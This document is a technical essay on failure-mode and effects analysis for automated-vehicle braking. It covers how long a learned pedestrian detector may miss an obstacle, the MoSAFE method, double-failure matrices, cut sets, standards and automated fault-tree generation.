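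*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which estimates the mean time between failures of automated vehicles, separates perception errors that can make a dangerous situation appear safe from those that make a safe situation appear dangerous. The first kind includes missed objects and estimates that place an object too far away or give it too high a speed. The second kind includes ghost objects and estimates that place an object too close or give it too low a speed. These errors could still cause harm if the car brakes hard and the driver behind runs into it.

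A "late" row can arise even when the planner works as intended. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for curves. On a bend, the radar is late to detect a slower vehicle ahead, so the car brakes too late and hits it.

Engineers can also pass information about the perception system's health across the interface. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) suggests a flag that shows whether perception is impaired, and a "heartbeat" signal, monitored on separate hardware, that stops if the processing unit fails. These signals would help when the computer fails or a lens is covered, but a detector that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat normally has no internal sign of the error, so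 the flag would stay off.

### Why "missing" is too coarse a row

The first row of the table, no entry for a pedestrian, lists the effect only as "may not brake". The effect depends on how long the entry is missing, because a tracker normally bridges short gaps. In the system described in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops an object after the detector misses it nine times in a row, and five further misses lead to a crash with a stopped car ahead. A single severity score therefore cannot describe both eight consecutive misses, which have almost no effect, and fourteen, which cause a collision.

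The average detection rate also does not determine whether the planner loses an object. A detector that misses every tenth image and one that misses ten consecutive images in every hundred both find the object 90 per cent of the time. With the nine-miss tracker, the first detector's gaps never reach the planner, but the second's make it lose the object.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also found, in simulations of a car following another vehicle, that detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection frequency of about 75 per cent. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. According to *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the standard detection and tracking scores weight all errors equally. An analyst who fills in the interface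 table from a supplier's benchmark results therefore lacks the most important figure, the length of the gaps.

Gaps in detection can also cause collisions after they end. In one simulated test of Apollo, an open-source driving system, *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) found that the software lost a pedestrian for a few images and planned a new path without them. It detected the pedestrian again too late to avoid a collision. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) tested a simulated motorway scenario in which the vehicle ahead was deliberately hidden from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. Emergency braking came late, and 27.3 per cent of the runs ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it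 as a new detection.

The row therefore needs an error pattern, which describes errors by their size and duration. Engineers can write such a pattern in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. *RTAMT* (2025), a tool that monitors such statements while a system runs, has a perception requirement that tolerates brief errors. A simplified version is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,\tau]}(\text{err} < c)$$

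which means that at every moment ($\mathbf{G}$), the error must fall below $c$ at some point within the next $\tau$ seconds ($\mathbf{F}$). The choice of pattern matters. A detector that finds a pedestrian in one image out of every ten could satisfy this formula while missing them 90 per cent of the time. To rule that out, the analyst has to limit the total number of misses as well as the length of each gap.

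### How long may the detector miss an obstacle?

The stopping-distance formula behind the detector's requirement also gives the tolerable gap. A car that travels at $v$, brakes at $a$ and could detect a stationary obstacle at distance $R$ has $R - v^2/2a$ to spare. Dividing this by the speed, and subtracting the delay $t$ between an image and the start of braking, gives the longest gap that still allows the car to stop:

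$$T = \frac{R - v^2/2a}{v} - t$$

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² needs 33 metres to stop. If it can detect the obstacle at 60 metres, it has 27 metres to spare, which it covers in 1.3 seconds. At ten images a second, the detector can miss the obstacle in the first 13 images and the car can still stop in time. A chain delay of 0.2 seconds, which is normal for the braking function, cuts the spare time to 1.1 seconds. If every component runs at its limit, the delay is 0.6 seconds and 0.7 seconds remain.

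Severity rises steeply once the gap exceeds the limit. Ignoring the delay, a 1.5-second miss leads to an impact at about 6 m/s, and a 2-second miss to one at almost 13 m/s. The limit also changes quickly with speed and road grip, as the following gaps show for a detection range of 60 metres and no delay.

| Speed | Dry road, 6 m/s² | Wet road, 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 2.8 s | 2.1 s |
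| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 1.3 s | 0.5 s |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 0.3 s | Cannot stop even with perfect detection |

The calculation assumes that the gap comes at the start and that the car brakes fully as soon as the gap ends. If the planner instead waits until the obstacle is 33 metres away before braking fully, there is no margin for a gap at that moment. The tolerable gap therefore depends on the planner's braking policy as well as the detector, so the table cannot give one general value.

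### Working backwards from the vehicle

The most complete treatment of error patterns is STEAM, a model of how errors over time lead to harm, together with MoSAFE, an analysis method built on it. Both appeared in 2024 and extend ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. STEAM adds two ideas to the standard's causal chain. A hazardous behaviour pattern describes how far, and for how long, the vehicle must depart from its intended behaviour to cause harm. A hazardous error pattern describes the errors in one component that would lead to that behaviour. MoSAFE works backwards from the vehicle's behaviour to the component's errors, the opposite direction to an FMEA.

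The developers demonstrated it on an automated speed control feature approaching a stationary vehicle. The car starts 117.5 metres away, travelling at 15 m/s. The planner brakes gently, at 1 m/s², to stop five metres short, but can brake at up to 8 m/s² if necessary. The developers interrupted the braking in a simple mathematical model of the car and planner. During an interruption, the car behaves as if the road were clear and accelerates if it is below its set speed. For each total length of interruption, they calculated the worst possible impact speed and the matching injury class, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal).

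| Total time without braking | Highest impact speed | Worst injury class |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| 3.57 to 7.83 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

These are hazardous behaviour patterns, and the table gives a severity score for each duration instead of a single score. It needs only total durations because the developers used a theorem that one continuous interruption is at least as dangerous as several shorter ones with the same total. In their example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 m/s, while a single interruption of 2.39 seconds was enough to cause the same impact.

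The next stage is to work backwards through the components and find which inputs to each one would produce the bad output. The full set of these inputs is called the weakest precondition, a term from the mathematics of proving programs correct. The steps for the braking example are as follows.

1. **Planner:** It stops braking whenever the tracker reports a clear road. Ignoring delays, each moment without a tracked vehicle is a moment without braking, so the two patterns are the same. With steps of a tenth of a second, the hazard begins at 19 steps out of the 150 that the approach lasts.
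2. **Tracker:** It drops the vehicle only after a fixed number of consecutive misses by the detector. The exact set of detector errors that leads to 19 lost steps is awkward to write down. But the tracker can only hide misses and never adds any, so at least 19 misses must have occurred. The developers used this simpler condition. It includes some harmless sequences but leaves out no dangerous one.
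3. **Detector:** The reasoning stops here, because nobody can work backwards through a neural network to the images that cause it to fail. Engineers instead test how often the pattern occurs in each kind of condition, such as fog or unusual vehicles.

The resulting requirement on the learned component is that, in any approach of this kind, the probability of 19 or more misses in 150 images must stay below a limit derived from the acceptable crash rate.

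The developers then checked the method against a complete automated driving system in a detailed simulator. Once matched to this system's braking and delays, the model predicted that up to 16 consecutive misses would be safe, of which the car could tolerate seven and the tracker would hide nine. The developers injected misses at the worst moment of the approach and ran each length 100 times. The car never crashed with 23 misses, crashed in 17 per cent of runs with 24, and crashed in every run with 27. The model was cautious mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible during a gap, whereas the real software accelerated less.

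This is good evidence that the method is conservative for one scenario and one driving system. But the developers based their requirement on the simulated threshold of 24 misses in the 56 images taken during a normal stop, which gave up the safety margin between 16 and 24 misses. One hundred runs without a collision are also compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3 per cent.

### Errors in two inputs at once

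A planner may receive two faulty inputs at once, such as a vehicle that the tracker keeps losing and a speed reading that is too low. Each error might be tolerable alone but not combined with the other. MoSAFE therefore calculates the limit for each input assuming the other is at its worst permitted value. In the speed control example, it finds the longest safe interruption for a car whose brakes also respond too weakly.

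The developers then drew a fault tree with three branches: too many misses, too large a speed error, or both. They dropped the last branch because the two errors were independent in their system and each was rare, so the probability of a hazard is roughly the sum of the probabilities of the other two branches. This still assumes a single failure, but it is safer than an ordinary FMEA because it allows everything else to be as bad as its specification permits, rather than nominal. This approach would also have caught the four slow components in the braking function, each within its limit of 0.15 seconds. It still requires the errors to be independent, which is harder to defend for a camera and a lidar observing the same pedestrian. The developers note that redundant sensors need a joint pattern.

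Weak braking on its own had little effect. A planner that under-brakes by 14 per cent overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres, because it keeps recalculating and brakes harder later. Even at 50 per cent, the overshoot is under two metres, within the five-metre gap. An FMEA team scoring by judgement might well have given "insufficient braking" and "interrupted braking" the same severity.

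### What the error pattern gains

The main benefit of limiting how often 24 misses fall within 56 images is that a supplier can meet this requirement while dangerous misses stay in the FMEA, which a plain detection rate could not achieve. The limit permits short gaps in detection but counts long ones as failures. The supplier can test whether the requirement is met without having the planner.

The pattern also keeps the number of cases small. Fifty-six images, each with a hit or a miss, give 2⁵⁶ possible sequences, or about 72 quadrillion. MoSAFE reduces these to one threshold, which its developers confirmed with 500 simulations in 7.5 hours on a desktop computer. They estimate that searching random sequences without a model would have taken orders of magnitude more runs.

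Estimating how often the pattern occurs is harder. If a detector missed 10 per cent of images at random, 24 or more misses in 56 would occur about twice in ten billion approaches. But real misses cluster, because a dark coat that causes a miss in one image is still there in the next. Engineers therefore cannot calculate the pattern's frequency from the average miss rate and have to count clusters in recorded approaches, which takes far more data.

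The developers modelled six scenarios, including a slower car merging in front and a failure to yield at a stop sign, but they did not model steering errors. They expect that complicated traffic and decision logic will make exact reasoning intractable in some cases. Engineers would then have to test by simulation instead.

### What each new planner costs

After replacing a detector, engineers only have to measure how often the new network produces the same error pattern. Replacing the planner requires more work because it changes the pattern. If the planner in the 72 km/h example brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 6 to make the ride more comfortable, the tolerable gap falls from 1.3 seconds to 0.5, and the same detector might then fail its requirement. Engineers have to rebuild the behaviour patterns for every scenario and work backwards through the tracker again. If each of the six scenarios took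 7.5 hours to simulate, a planner release would need only about two days of simulation on one computer. Updating the models and checking that they match the new code would probably take much longer.

Duphily's guide requires engineers to repeat the affected part of the analysis after each design change and carry the results up to the level of the whole system. It gives the example of a team that did not do this when it replaced the cells in a satellite's solar panels with a newer type, which needed fewer cells in each string. The team kept most of the old FMEA, in which one row gave severity 3 to a diode failing short while its string was in shadow. In the old design, the resistance of the longer string had limited the current. In the new one, the same failure could let 6 to 8 amperes flow, and all the cells failed at 5 amperes in a test. The satellite would have lost all its power. The team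 found the problem only because a reviewer asked how much power the failure would take away, and by then production had started.

MoSAFE also needs an interface that people can read. Some newer driving systems train perception and planning together and connect them with tokens, which are sets of numbers with no fixed meaning. A decoder can turn tokens into an object list, but some information is lost. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the tokens carry information about objects that the planner did not detect. A pedestrian missing from the decoded list may therefore still affect the car's path, and the "missing" row of an interface FMEA would not predict what the car does. MoSAFE's developers accept that its backward reasoning does not apply to systems made up mainly of neural networks.

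## How fast does the analysis grow when two failures are considered together?

An interface table shows what passes between two components, but each row describes only one failure, so no row covers the case in which the radar cable breaks and the detector then misses a pedestrian. A multiple-failure FMEA also records the effects of two or more failures together. Its simplest form is the double-failure matrix. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of failure modes, so engineers have devised several ways to leave pairs out. Most of these methods assume that failures are rare, which is not true of a learned component's errors.

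### The double-failure matrix

The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a grid that lists every failure mode down the side and again along the top. Each cell gives the effect of the two failures together. An ordinary FMEA covers only the diagonal, where each failure mode is paired with itself and the cell gives the effect of that single failure.

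Their example is a fuel system with two parallel lines, each of which has a block valve followed by a control valve. Any valve can stick open or closed, which gives eight failure modes, none of which does serious harm alone. These form 28 pairs, four of which are impossible because one valve cannot stick open and closed at once. Of the other 24, two leave the fuel flowing (both valves in one line stick open) and four cut it off (one valve in each line sticks closed).

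The handbook then uses the method to compare designs. Adding a fifth valve that links the two lines in the middle reduces the number of pairs of failures that cut off the fuel from four to two. If the block valve sticks closed in one line and the control valve sticks closed in the other, fuel can now cross over, unless the fifth valve sticks closed as well. The new design is better, but a matrix of pairs does not show the two combinations of three failures that still cut off the fuel.

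The matrix below covers the braking function. The car travels at 50 km/h on a dry road, and a pedestrian comes into view 30 metres ahead. With everything working, the car starts to brake after 0.2 seconds, slows at 8 m/s² and stops with 15.2 metres to spare. A missed pedestrian delays braking by half a second, because the tracker must rely on the radar alone. Losing the radar delays it by 0.2 seconds, because the tracker needs more camera images. Each cell gives the room left when the car stops, or the speed at which it hits the pedestrian, calculated from the stopping-distance formula. The failure sizes are illustrative.

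| | Detector misses pedestrian | Detector 0.25 s late | Radar has no output | Tracker 0.4 s slow | Brakes at half force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector misses pedestrian** | 8.2 m | Excluded | Hits at 50 km/h | 2.7 m | Hits at 20 km/h |
| **Detector 0.25 s late** | | 11.7 m | 8.9 m | 6.1 m | Hits at 6 km/h |
| **Radar has no output** | | | 12.4 m | 6.8 m | 0.3 m |
| **Tracker 0.4 s slow** | | | | 9.6 m | Hits at 16 km/h |
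| **Brakes at half force** | | | | | 3.1 m |

The car stops in time after every single failure, but four of the nine possible pairs end in a collision. Only one of the four, the missed pedestrian with a dead radar, involves a component and its back-up. In the other three, both failures use up part of the same 15.2-metre margin. For example, a late detector takes 3.5 metres and weak brakes take 12.1, for a total of 15.6. An analyst looking for failed back-ups would not have paired these failures.

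The cells below the diagonal are empty because they would repeat the ones above, but they become useful when the order of the failures matters. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), a study of an automated driving system designed to keep working after a fault, lists the primary fault down the side of the matrix and the secondary fault along the top, so each order has its own cell. Bluvband and Polak's patent, *System and Method for Bouncing Failure Analysis* (2013), keeps half the matrix and marks the order with a symbol in the cell. In one of its examples, a cracked casing and high humidity, damp air does no harm if it clears before the casing cracks but can cause a failure if it comes afterwards.

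### Excluding impossible pairs

The braking matrix excludes one cell on the assumption that a component fails in only one way at a time. That usually holds for simple parts. *Failure Mode Modular De-Composition* (Clark, 2013) analyzes a temperature-sensing circuit with three resistors, each of which can fail open or short. The six failure modes make 15 pairs, and removing the three in which the same resistor is both open and short leaves 12 to analyze. Clark warns, however, that the failure modes of a complex part, such as a chip with several separate modules, may not exclude each other.

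A learned detector is more like the chip than the resistor because it can fail in several ways at once. It cannot both miss a pedestrian and report the same pedestrian late, but in a single image it can miss one pedestrian, report a second late and report a third who isn't there. The exclusion is therefore valid for failures involving the same pedestrian, but not for a scene with several pedestrians.

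Excluding contradictory pairs saves very little work in large systems. In a system of 250 parts with four failure modes each, 1,500 pairs are contradictory, or 0.3 per cent of the total.

### Counting the cases

With $N$ failure modes, the number of pairs and triples is

$$\binom{N}{2} = \frac{N(N-1)}{2} \qquad \binom{N}{3} = \frac{N(N-1)(N-2)}{6}$$

A system with 1,000 failure modes has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. If the order in which the failures occur matters, the pairs double to 999,000 and the triples increase sixfold. At five minutes a case, one engineer could analyse the single failures in about two weeks but would need more than 20 years for the unordered pairs.

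Clark instead counts how many other components an analyst must check for each failure. For 100 components with three failure modes each, that is 100 × 99 × 3 = 29,700 checks. He puts double failures at 100 × 99 × 98 × 3, or about 2.9 million, but that formula includes the three modes of only one of the two failed parts. Counting the modes of both, and each pair once, gives about 4.4 million. The counts leave out another difficulty Clark raises. A failure can change the layout of the circuit, so the analyst has to work out the second failure in what is in effect a different circuit.

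Learned components multiply the count again. Take 20 failure modes for the braking function: the detector's eight from the functional table, and three each for the radar, tracker, planner and brakes. They make 190 pairs. But how long an error lasts can decide whether it causes a crash, and the same error has different effects on a motorway and in a village. If each failure can last five different lengths of time and there are ten driving situations, the number of cases is

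$$190 \times 5 \times 5 \times 10 = 47{,}500$$

The 20 single failures would need only 1,000 cases under the same conditions. MoSAFE's developers needed about 54 seconds for each simulated approach to a stationary vehicle. At that speed, running each of the 47,500 cases once would take a month on one computer. Running each 100 times, as they did, would take about eight years.

### Keeping only the likely pairs

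The best-documented way of shortening the list comes from the University of Wales, Aberystwyth, where researchers built programs that fill in an FMEA for a car's electrical circuits. *Combining Functional and Structural Reasoning for Safety Analysis of Electrical Designs* (Price, Pugh and colleagues, 1997) describes one of these programs, FLAME.

1. The engineer imports the circuit diagram, describes the functions it should perform, such as "dipped beam", and links each function to the state of components. The dipped beam is on, for example, when the dipped lamps are active.
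2. The engineer lists the events to try, such as closing and opening each switch.
3. The program simulates the working circuit through these events and records which functions occur.
4. It then repeats the simulation with each failure in turn. Any function that is missing, or that occurs when it should not, is an effect of that failure.

If the wire from the dipped beam switch breaks, for example, closing the switch produces "no lights" instead of the expected "dipped beam". In the simulation, each resistance is zero, infinite or something in between, and each component is either active or inactive, so engineers can run it before they have settled details such as wire lengths. They still check the report, fill in any entries the program leaves blank, and take responsibility for the result.

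AutoSteve, a later version of FLAME, came into regular use at several car makers, at first for single failures only. Price and Taylor (1997), in *Multiple Fault Diagnosis from FMEA*, extended it to combinations. They estimated the likelihood of each combination by multiplying the likelihoods of its individual failures, and simulated every combination more likely than one in a billion, except those with contradictory failures of one part. They then discarded any combination whose effects were the same as those of one of its failures alone, or were just the effects of all its failures added together. For example, they would discard a pair in which one failure disables the main headlights and the other disables the dipped ones, because the pair has no additional effect.

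They tried this on the exterior lights of a typical car, which have 90 components and 214 failure modes.

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| All combinations of any size | About 2.6 × 10⁶⁴ |
| All pairs | 22,791 |
| Combinations above one in a billion, including single failures | 6,735 |
| Cases left for the engineer | 342 (214 single, 128 multiple) |

The likelihood rule therefore kept 6,521 multiple failures. Some of these may have been triples, so it kept at most 29 per cent of the pairs. Only 128 of the multiple failures, about 2 per cent, showed an effect that the single failures did not, and an engineer could realistically read these along with the single failures. The simulation took an hour and a half on a 1990s workstation. Their later paper, *Automated multiple failure FMEA* (2002), reports that the strategy worked well on a range of electrical subsystems and that approximate failure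 rates were good enough to choose the combinations. The finding about failure rates is plausible, since an error of a factor of two matters little when the likelihoods range over many powers of ten.

The likelihood rule removes few pairs that involve a learned component, because learned components make errors too often. Suppose the detector misses 2.9 per cent of pedestrians and the radar is out of action in one encounter in ten million. The chance of both is about three in a billion, so the pair stays on the list. Two hardware failures as rare as the radar's would have a joint chance of one in a hundred trillion, so that pair would be removed. In the 20-mode braking function, if every detector error is about as common as a miss and every other failure about as rare as the radar's, the rule removes the 66 pairs that do not involve the detector and keeps the other 124. Adding a second learned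 component, such as a network that predicts where pedestrians will walk, would leave even fewer pairs to remove. Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the failures are independent, which is doubtful when darkness affects both.

Discarding combinations with no new effect is more robust. The rule depends on what a combination does, not how often it occurs, so it also works for learned components. In the braking matrix it would keep the four collisions and drop the other five pairs. But the program must simulate every candidate before it can apply the rule, and the simulator must be able to represent lateness. A simulator that has only the states "active" and "inactive" would record a late detector as working. Price and Taylor mention a similar weakness: a wire can be active yet carry too little current to switch a relay.

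They also acknowledge that AutoSteve analyses one subsystem at a time, while some of the worst design problems come from interactions between subsystems. This limitation matters more for a self-driving car, where perception, planning and braking are separate subsystems. Three of the four collisions in the matrix combine a perception failure with weak brakes.

### Working from the collision

Another way to shorten the list is to start with an outcome and keep only the combinations that produce it. Bluvband and Polak build a separate matrix for each end effect. They first remove every failure mode that causes the effect alone, since adding a second failure to it shows nothing new. Then they remove the modes that could never contribute to the effect. This leaves a small matrix of possible pairs. They find triples by fixing one failure and searching the rest in the same way.

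A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that causes the outcome, but would not if any one of them were removed. Adding the detector's one-metre sideways error to the five failures in the braking matrix gives six failures, which have 63 possible combinations, including single failures. As far as the matrix shows, a collision has only five minimal cut sets: the sideways error alone and the four pairs that result in the pedestrian being hit. Any larger combination that contains one of these is not minimal.

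In *Multiple failure mode and effects analysis*, Pickard, Müller and Bertsche proposed combining several failures into one entry that an analyst can score like an ordinary row. Xiao and colleagues (2011) objected, in *Multiple failure modes analysis and weighted risk priority number evaluation in FMEA*, that this did not specify which failures to combine, and proposed using the minimal cut sets. The two ideas work well together because analysts can use the cut sets to choose the rows and the combined scores to rank them.

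Occurrence scores are ranks, so the analyst has to score a combined row from the underlying probabilities. Multiplying or averaging the ranks would give a meaningless number. On one scale derived from Pickard and his colleagues' work, a probability of one in a hundred scores 6, one in a thousand scores 4 and one in a million scores 1. If two independent failures each score 6, the analyst multiplies their probabilities to get one in ten thousand, which scores 3.

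Each cut set also needs a severity score. According to *An Integrated FTA-FMEA Model for Risk Analysis of Engineering Systems* (Shafiee, Enjema and Kolios, 2019), Xiao and colleagues scored only occurrence and treated all cut sets as equally important, which gave every component the same severity. This may have been reasonable because their system could not be repaired, but it would not be for the braking function, where one pair of failures leads to a 6 km/h bump and another to an impact at 50 km/h.

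In their study of the valves that seal an undersea oil well in an emergency, Shafiee and colleagues keep one row per component and multiply its risk priority number by a weight from 1 to 10. The weight depends on how much more likely the system is to fail when that component has failed than when it works. In the detector and radar example, if the radar is dead, the car hits 2.9 per cent of the pedestrians it meets, so the radar's weight is 6 or 7. If the detector misses someone, the car hits them only if the radar is also dead, which happens one time in ten million, so the detector's weight is 1. The radar gets the higher weight, although it seldom fails, because the car relies on it whenever the detector misses someone.

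This keeps the table at $N$ rows and still includes some information about pairs, but an engineer reading it cannot see which pairs produced the weight. Shafiee and colleagues also assume that causes are independent and leave double failures out of the table.

For learned components, it is better to narrow down the failure pairs by working back from the outcome than by likelihood, because this does not discard pairs for being rare. However, someone must first know which combinations cause the collision. Engineers usually find cut sets with fault trees, which record whether an event happened but not how long it lasted, so "detector misses pedestrian" is treated the same however long the miss lasts.

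### Grouping failure modes into families

A medium-sized system may have hundreds of failure modes, so Bluvband and Polak sort them into families. Cracks, holes and breaks in a casing are grouped as sealing problems, and rain, snow and fog as high humidity. If 300 failure modes fit into 30 families, there are 435 pairs of families to consider instead of 44,850 pairs of failure modes.

The analyst is then assuming that the members of a family behave alike in combination as well as alone. A crack and a hole probably do. For the detector, an analyst might merge "misses pedestrian" and "0.25 s late" into "pedestrian not reported in time", since the car stops with room to spare after either failure alone. With the radar dead, however, the car still stops with 8.9 metres left after a late report, but collides at full speed after a miss. Families for a learned component therefore have to be based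 on what the next component receives and for how long, which an engineer can know only after studying the tracker and planner.

### Limits in car and aircraft standards

Standards shorten the list by limiting how many faults an analyst must combine. In ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions of a car's electronics, the usual limit is two. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* reports that the standard treats combinations of more than two faults as safe unless the safety concept requires otherwise. The researchers evaluated all double faults by model checking, in which a program searches every state that a model of the system can reach. They stopped at two faults partly to keep the number of states manageable.

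Not all pairs need equal attention. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a software vendor's guide, notes that the dual-point failures the standard addresses include at least those where one fault affects a component and the other affects the safety mechanism meant to protect against the first fault. If each failure is paired only with its own safety mechanism, the number of cases grows in proportion to $N$ instead of $N^2$. Twenty failure modes would then need at most about 20 extra cases if each had one mechanism. But this would miss the late detector with weak brakes, because neither protects against the other.

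*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) quotes a clause of ISO 26262 that requires analysts to consider combinations of more than two failures when the safety concept relies on redundant safety mechanisms. Suppose the braking function gains a lidar, a laser scanner that can also confirm a pedestrian. The function now loses all its sensors only if the camera, radar and lidar all fail, and a matrix of pairs would miss that case. Analysts would have to examine triples, and 20 failure modes form 1,140 of them.

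It is not obvious which errors of learned components should count towards the limit. A detector that misses a pedestrian in the dark has not malfunctioned in the sense of ISO 26262, and ISO 21448 covers its weakness instead. If an analyst nevertheless counts each miss as a fault, then a miss by the camera's detector, a miss by the lidar's detector and a broken radar cable make three faults, and the case is left out although only the broken cable is rare. It would be safer to count only malfunctions and to treat learned errors as conditions that may be present at any time. For the braking function without the lidar, combining the 54 possible pairs of faults outside the detector with each of the eight detector errors, or with no detector error, gives 486 cases before any durations or driving situations are considered.

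Aircraft regulators decide which combinations of failures matter by probability and by whether anyone can notice a failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) tells designers to assume that further failures follow the first during the same flight, unless they show that the joint probability is "extremely improbable", conventionally about one in a billion per flight hour. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the agency added a requirement that manufacturers limit the likelihood of two failures that together would cause a catastrophe, if either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The agency explained that its earlier rules had not prevented it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure plus one more could cause an accident.

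Regulators sometimes specify which pairs of failures to consider. For aircraft that rely on their flight controls to prevent dangerous vibration, EASA's European certification standard *CS-25 Amendment 24* lists any two hydraulic failures, any two electrical failures, and any single failure combined with a probable hydraulic or electrical failure. Such a list is short because it draws on decades of experience with similar aircraft, and nobody has comparable experience with perception systems based on machine learning.

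The emphasis on hidden failures suits learned detectors, whose misses leave no sign. The 2024 aviation rule requires manufacturers to include the inspections they identify as necessary among the aircraft's mandatory limitations, so that mechanics find a hidden failure, such as a jammed valve, before a second failure occurs. This remedy does not transfer to learned detectors, because no inspection can show in advance which pedestrian a detector will miss.

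The supplement on monitoring and system response in the 2019 AIAG and VDA handbook partly accounts for a second failure within the automotive table. The analyst records how the car would detect a failure while driving, how it would respond, and what effect would remain. Each failure has two outcomes, depending on whether the monitoring works, so the table at most doubles in length. This helps with the dead radar because the tracker detects the missing messages. If the car then slows down or hands over to the driver, a missed pedestrian is less likely to coincide with a dead radar at full speed. The missed pedestrian itself gives the car nothing to monitor. The method therefore helps with a pair of failures if at least one can be detected, but not with two undetected errors by learned components.

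### Covering arrays

Software testers have a similar problem, since a program with many settings has far too many combinations to try them all. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined how many factors had to combine to trigger known faults. In a web browser, a single factor was enough to trigger 29 per cent of the faults, and one or two factors were enough for 76 per cent. In a NASA database system, the figures were 68 and 93 per cent. No fault they examined needed more than six factors.

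Testers can exploit this with a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of values for any two settings appears at least once. Three on/off settings have eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair: one with all three off, and three that each switch on a different two. The number of tests needed grows with the logarithm of the number of settings, because one test covers many pairs. Twenty on/off settings need only eight tests, and 1,000 need 14.

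Covering arrays are unsuitable for testing pairs of failures because one serious failure hides the effects of all the others, whereas every value of an ordinary setting is normal. If each failure mode were treated as an on/off factor, an array could cover all 499,500 pairs in 14 runs. However, each failure would be present in about half the runs, so a typical run would have some 500 failures at once. The car would crash or refuse to start every time, and nobody could tell which pair was responsible.

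These arrays do work for the driving situations. If light, weather, road type and speed each have three values, there are 81 situations, but nine tests are enough to cover every pair of values. An array can also include the failures if each run contains only one pair of them. The four factors are then the pair of failures, the length of the first failure, the length of the second, and the situation. With ten situations, 1,900 runs replace the 47,500, and every pair of failures still occurs in every situation and with every length of each failure.

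Most combinations of a particular pair of failures and situation with how long each failure lasts drop out. Kuhn and his colleagues' result does not justify dropping them. Software faults that need five conditions are rare, but the collision in the braking function depends on five (the two failures, how long each lasts and the situation). Their argument for testing small combinations also requires that the software's behaviour not depend on complex sequences of events and that its variables take only a few separate values. A tracker that drops a pedestrian after nine misses in a row does not meet the first requirement, and a camera image does not meet the second.

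The analysis needs fewer runs if a longer failure is never less dangerous than a shorter one. The analyst starts with the longest duration for one failure and the shortest for the other, then shortens the first after each collision and lengthens the second after each safe stop. At most nine runs are needed to sort all 25 combinations of durations into safe and dangerous, which reduces the 47,500 cases to at most 17,100 while still covering every pair and situation. The assumption holds for a detector that misses a stationary car, as MoSAFE's developers proved for their model. It can fail wherever the car monitors itself. For example, if the tracker reports a dead radar after half a second and the car then slows down, an undetected outage of 0.4 seconds may be more dangerous than one of four seconds.

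## Can the failure table be generated from a model of the architecture?

Minimal cut sets shorten the list of pairs, but someone first has to draw the fault tree they come from, and redraw it whenever the design changes. HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies) draws the tree automatically. Engineers describe how each component fails, and its program combines these descriptions with a diagram of the connections between components. Yiannis Papadopoulos and John McDermid introduced the method in 1999, and researchers at the University of Hull later developed it further.

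### Rules for each component

Engineers have usually already made the diagram in a design tool such as Simulink. For each component, they list the output deviations, which are the ways its output can be wrong. The usual ones are omission (no output when there should be one), commission (an output when there should be none), a wrong value and a wrong time. They then write a rule that links each deviation to its causes, which are faults inside the component or deviations arriving at its inputs. *Semi-Automatic FMEA supporting complex systems with combinations and sequences of failures* (Walker, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2009) gives these rules for a pump.

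| Deviation at the outlet | Causes |
|---|---|
| No flow | No power OR mechanical failure OR blockage OR no flow at the inlet |
| Flow when there should be none | Power when there should be none |
| Low flow | Partial blockage OR low power |
| High flow | High power |

The rules refer only to the pump and its own connections, so engineers can store them in a library and reuse them for similar pumps. But the program treats any deviation that no rule mentions as harmless. The rule for low flow leaves out low flow at the inlet, probably to keep the example short, so the program would find that a half-blocked pipe upstream has no effect beyond the pump.

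A rule can also turn one type of deviation into another. *Engineering Failure Analysis & Design Optimisation with HiP-HOPS*, by Papadopoulos, Walker and colleagues, gives the example of a component that shuts down when it receives bad data, so a wrong value at its input becomes an omission at its output.

Here is a simple set of rules for the braking function, covering only omissions.

| Component | Deviation | Causes |
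|---|---|---|
| Camera with detector | No report of the pedestrian | Detector misses the pedestrian |
| Radar | No echo reported | Radar fails |
| Tracker | Pedestrian not on the object list | (No report AND no echo) OR tracker crashes |
| Planner | No brake command | Pedestrian not on the object list OR planner crashes |
| Brakes | No braking | No brake command OR brakes fail |

### From a system failure to a table

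Engineers write the rules by hand, and the program does the rest.

1. It starts from a failure of the whole system, here "no braking", and looks up its causes in the rule for the last component.
2. Where a cause is a deviation at an input, the program follows the connection to the component that supplies the input and substitutes that component's rule.
3. It repeats this until only internal faults remain. The result is a fault tree.
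4. It reduces the tree to its minimal cut sets.
5. It turns the cut sets around into a table, in which each failure mode has a row for what it causes alone and further rows for what it causes together with others.

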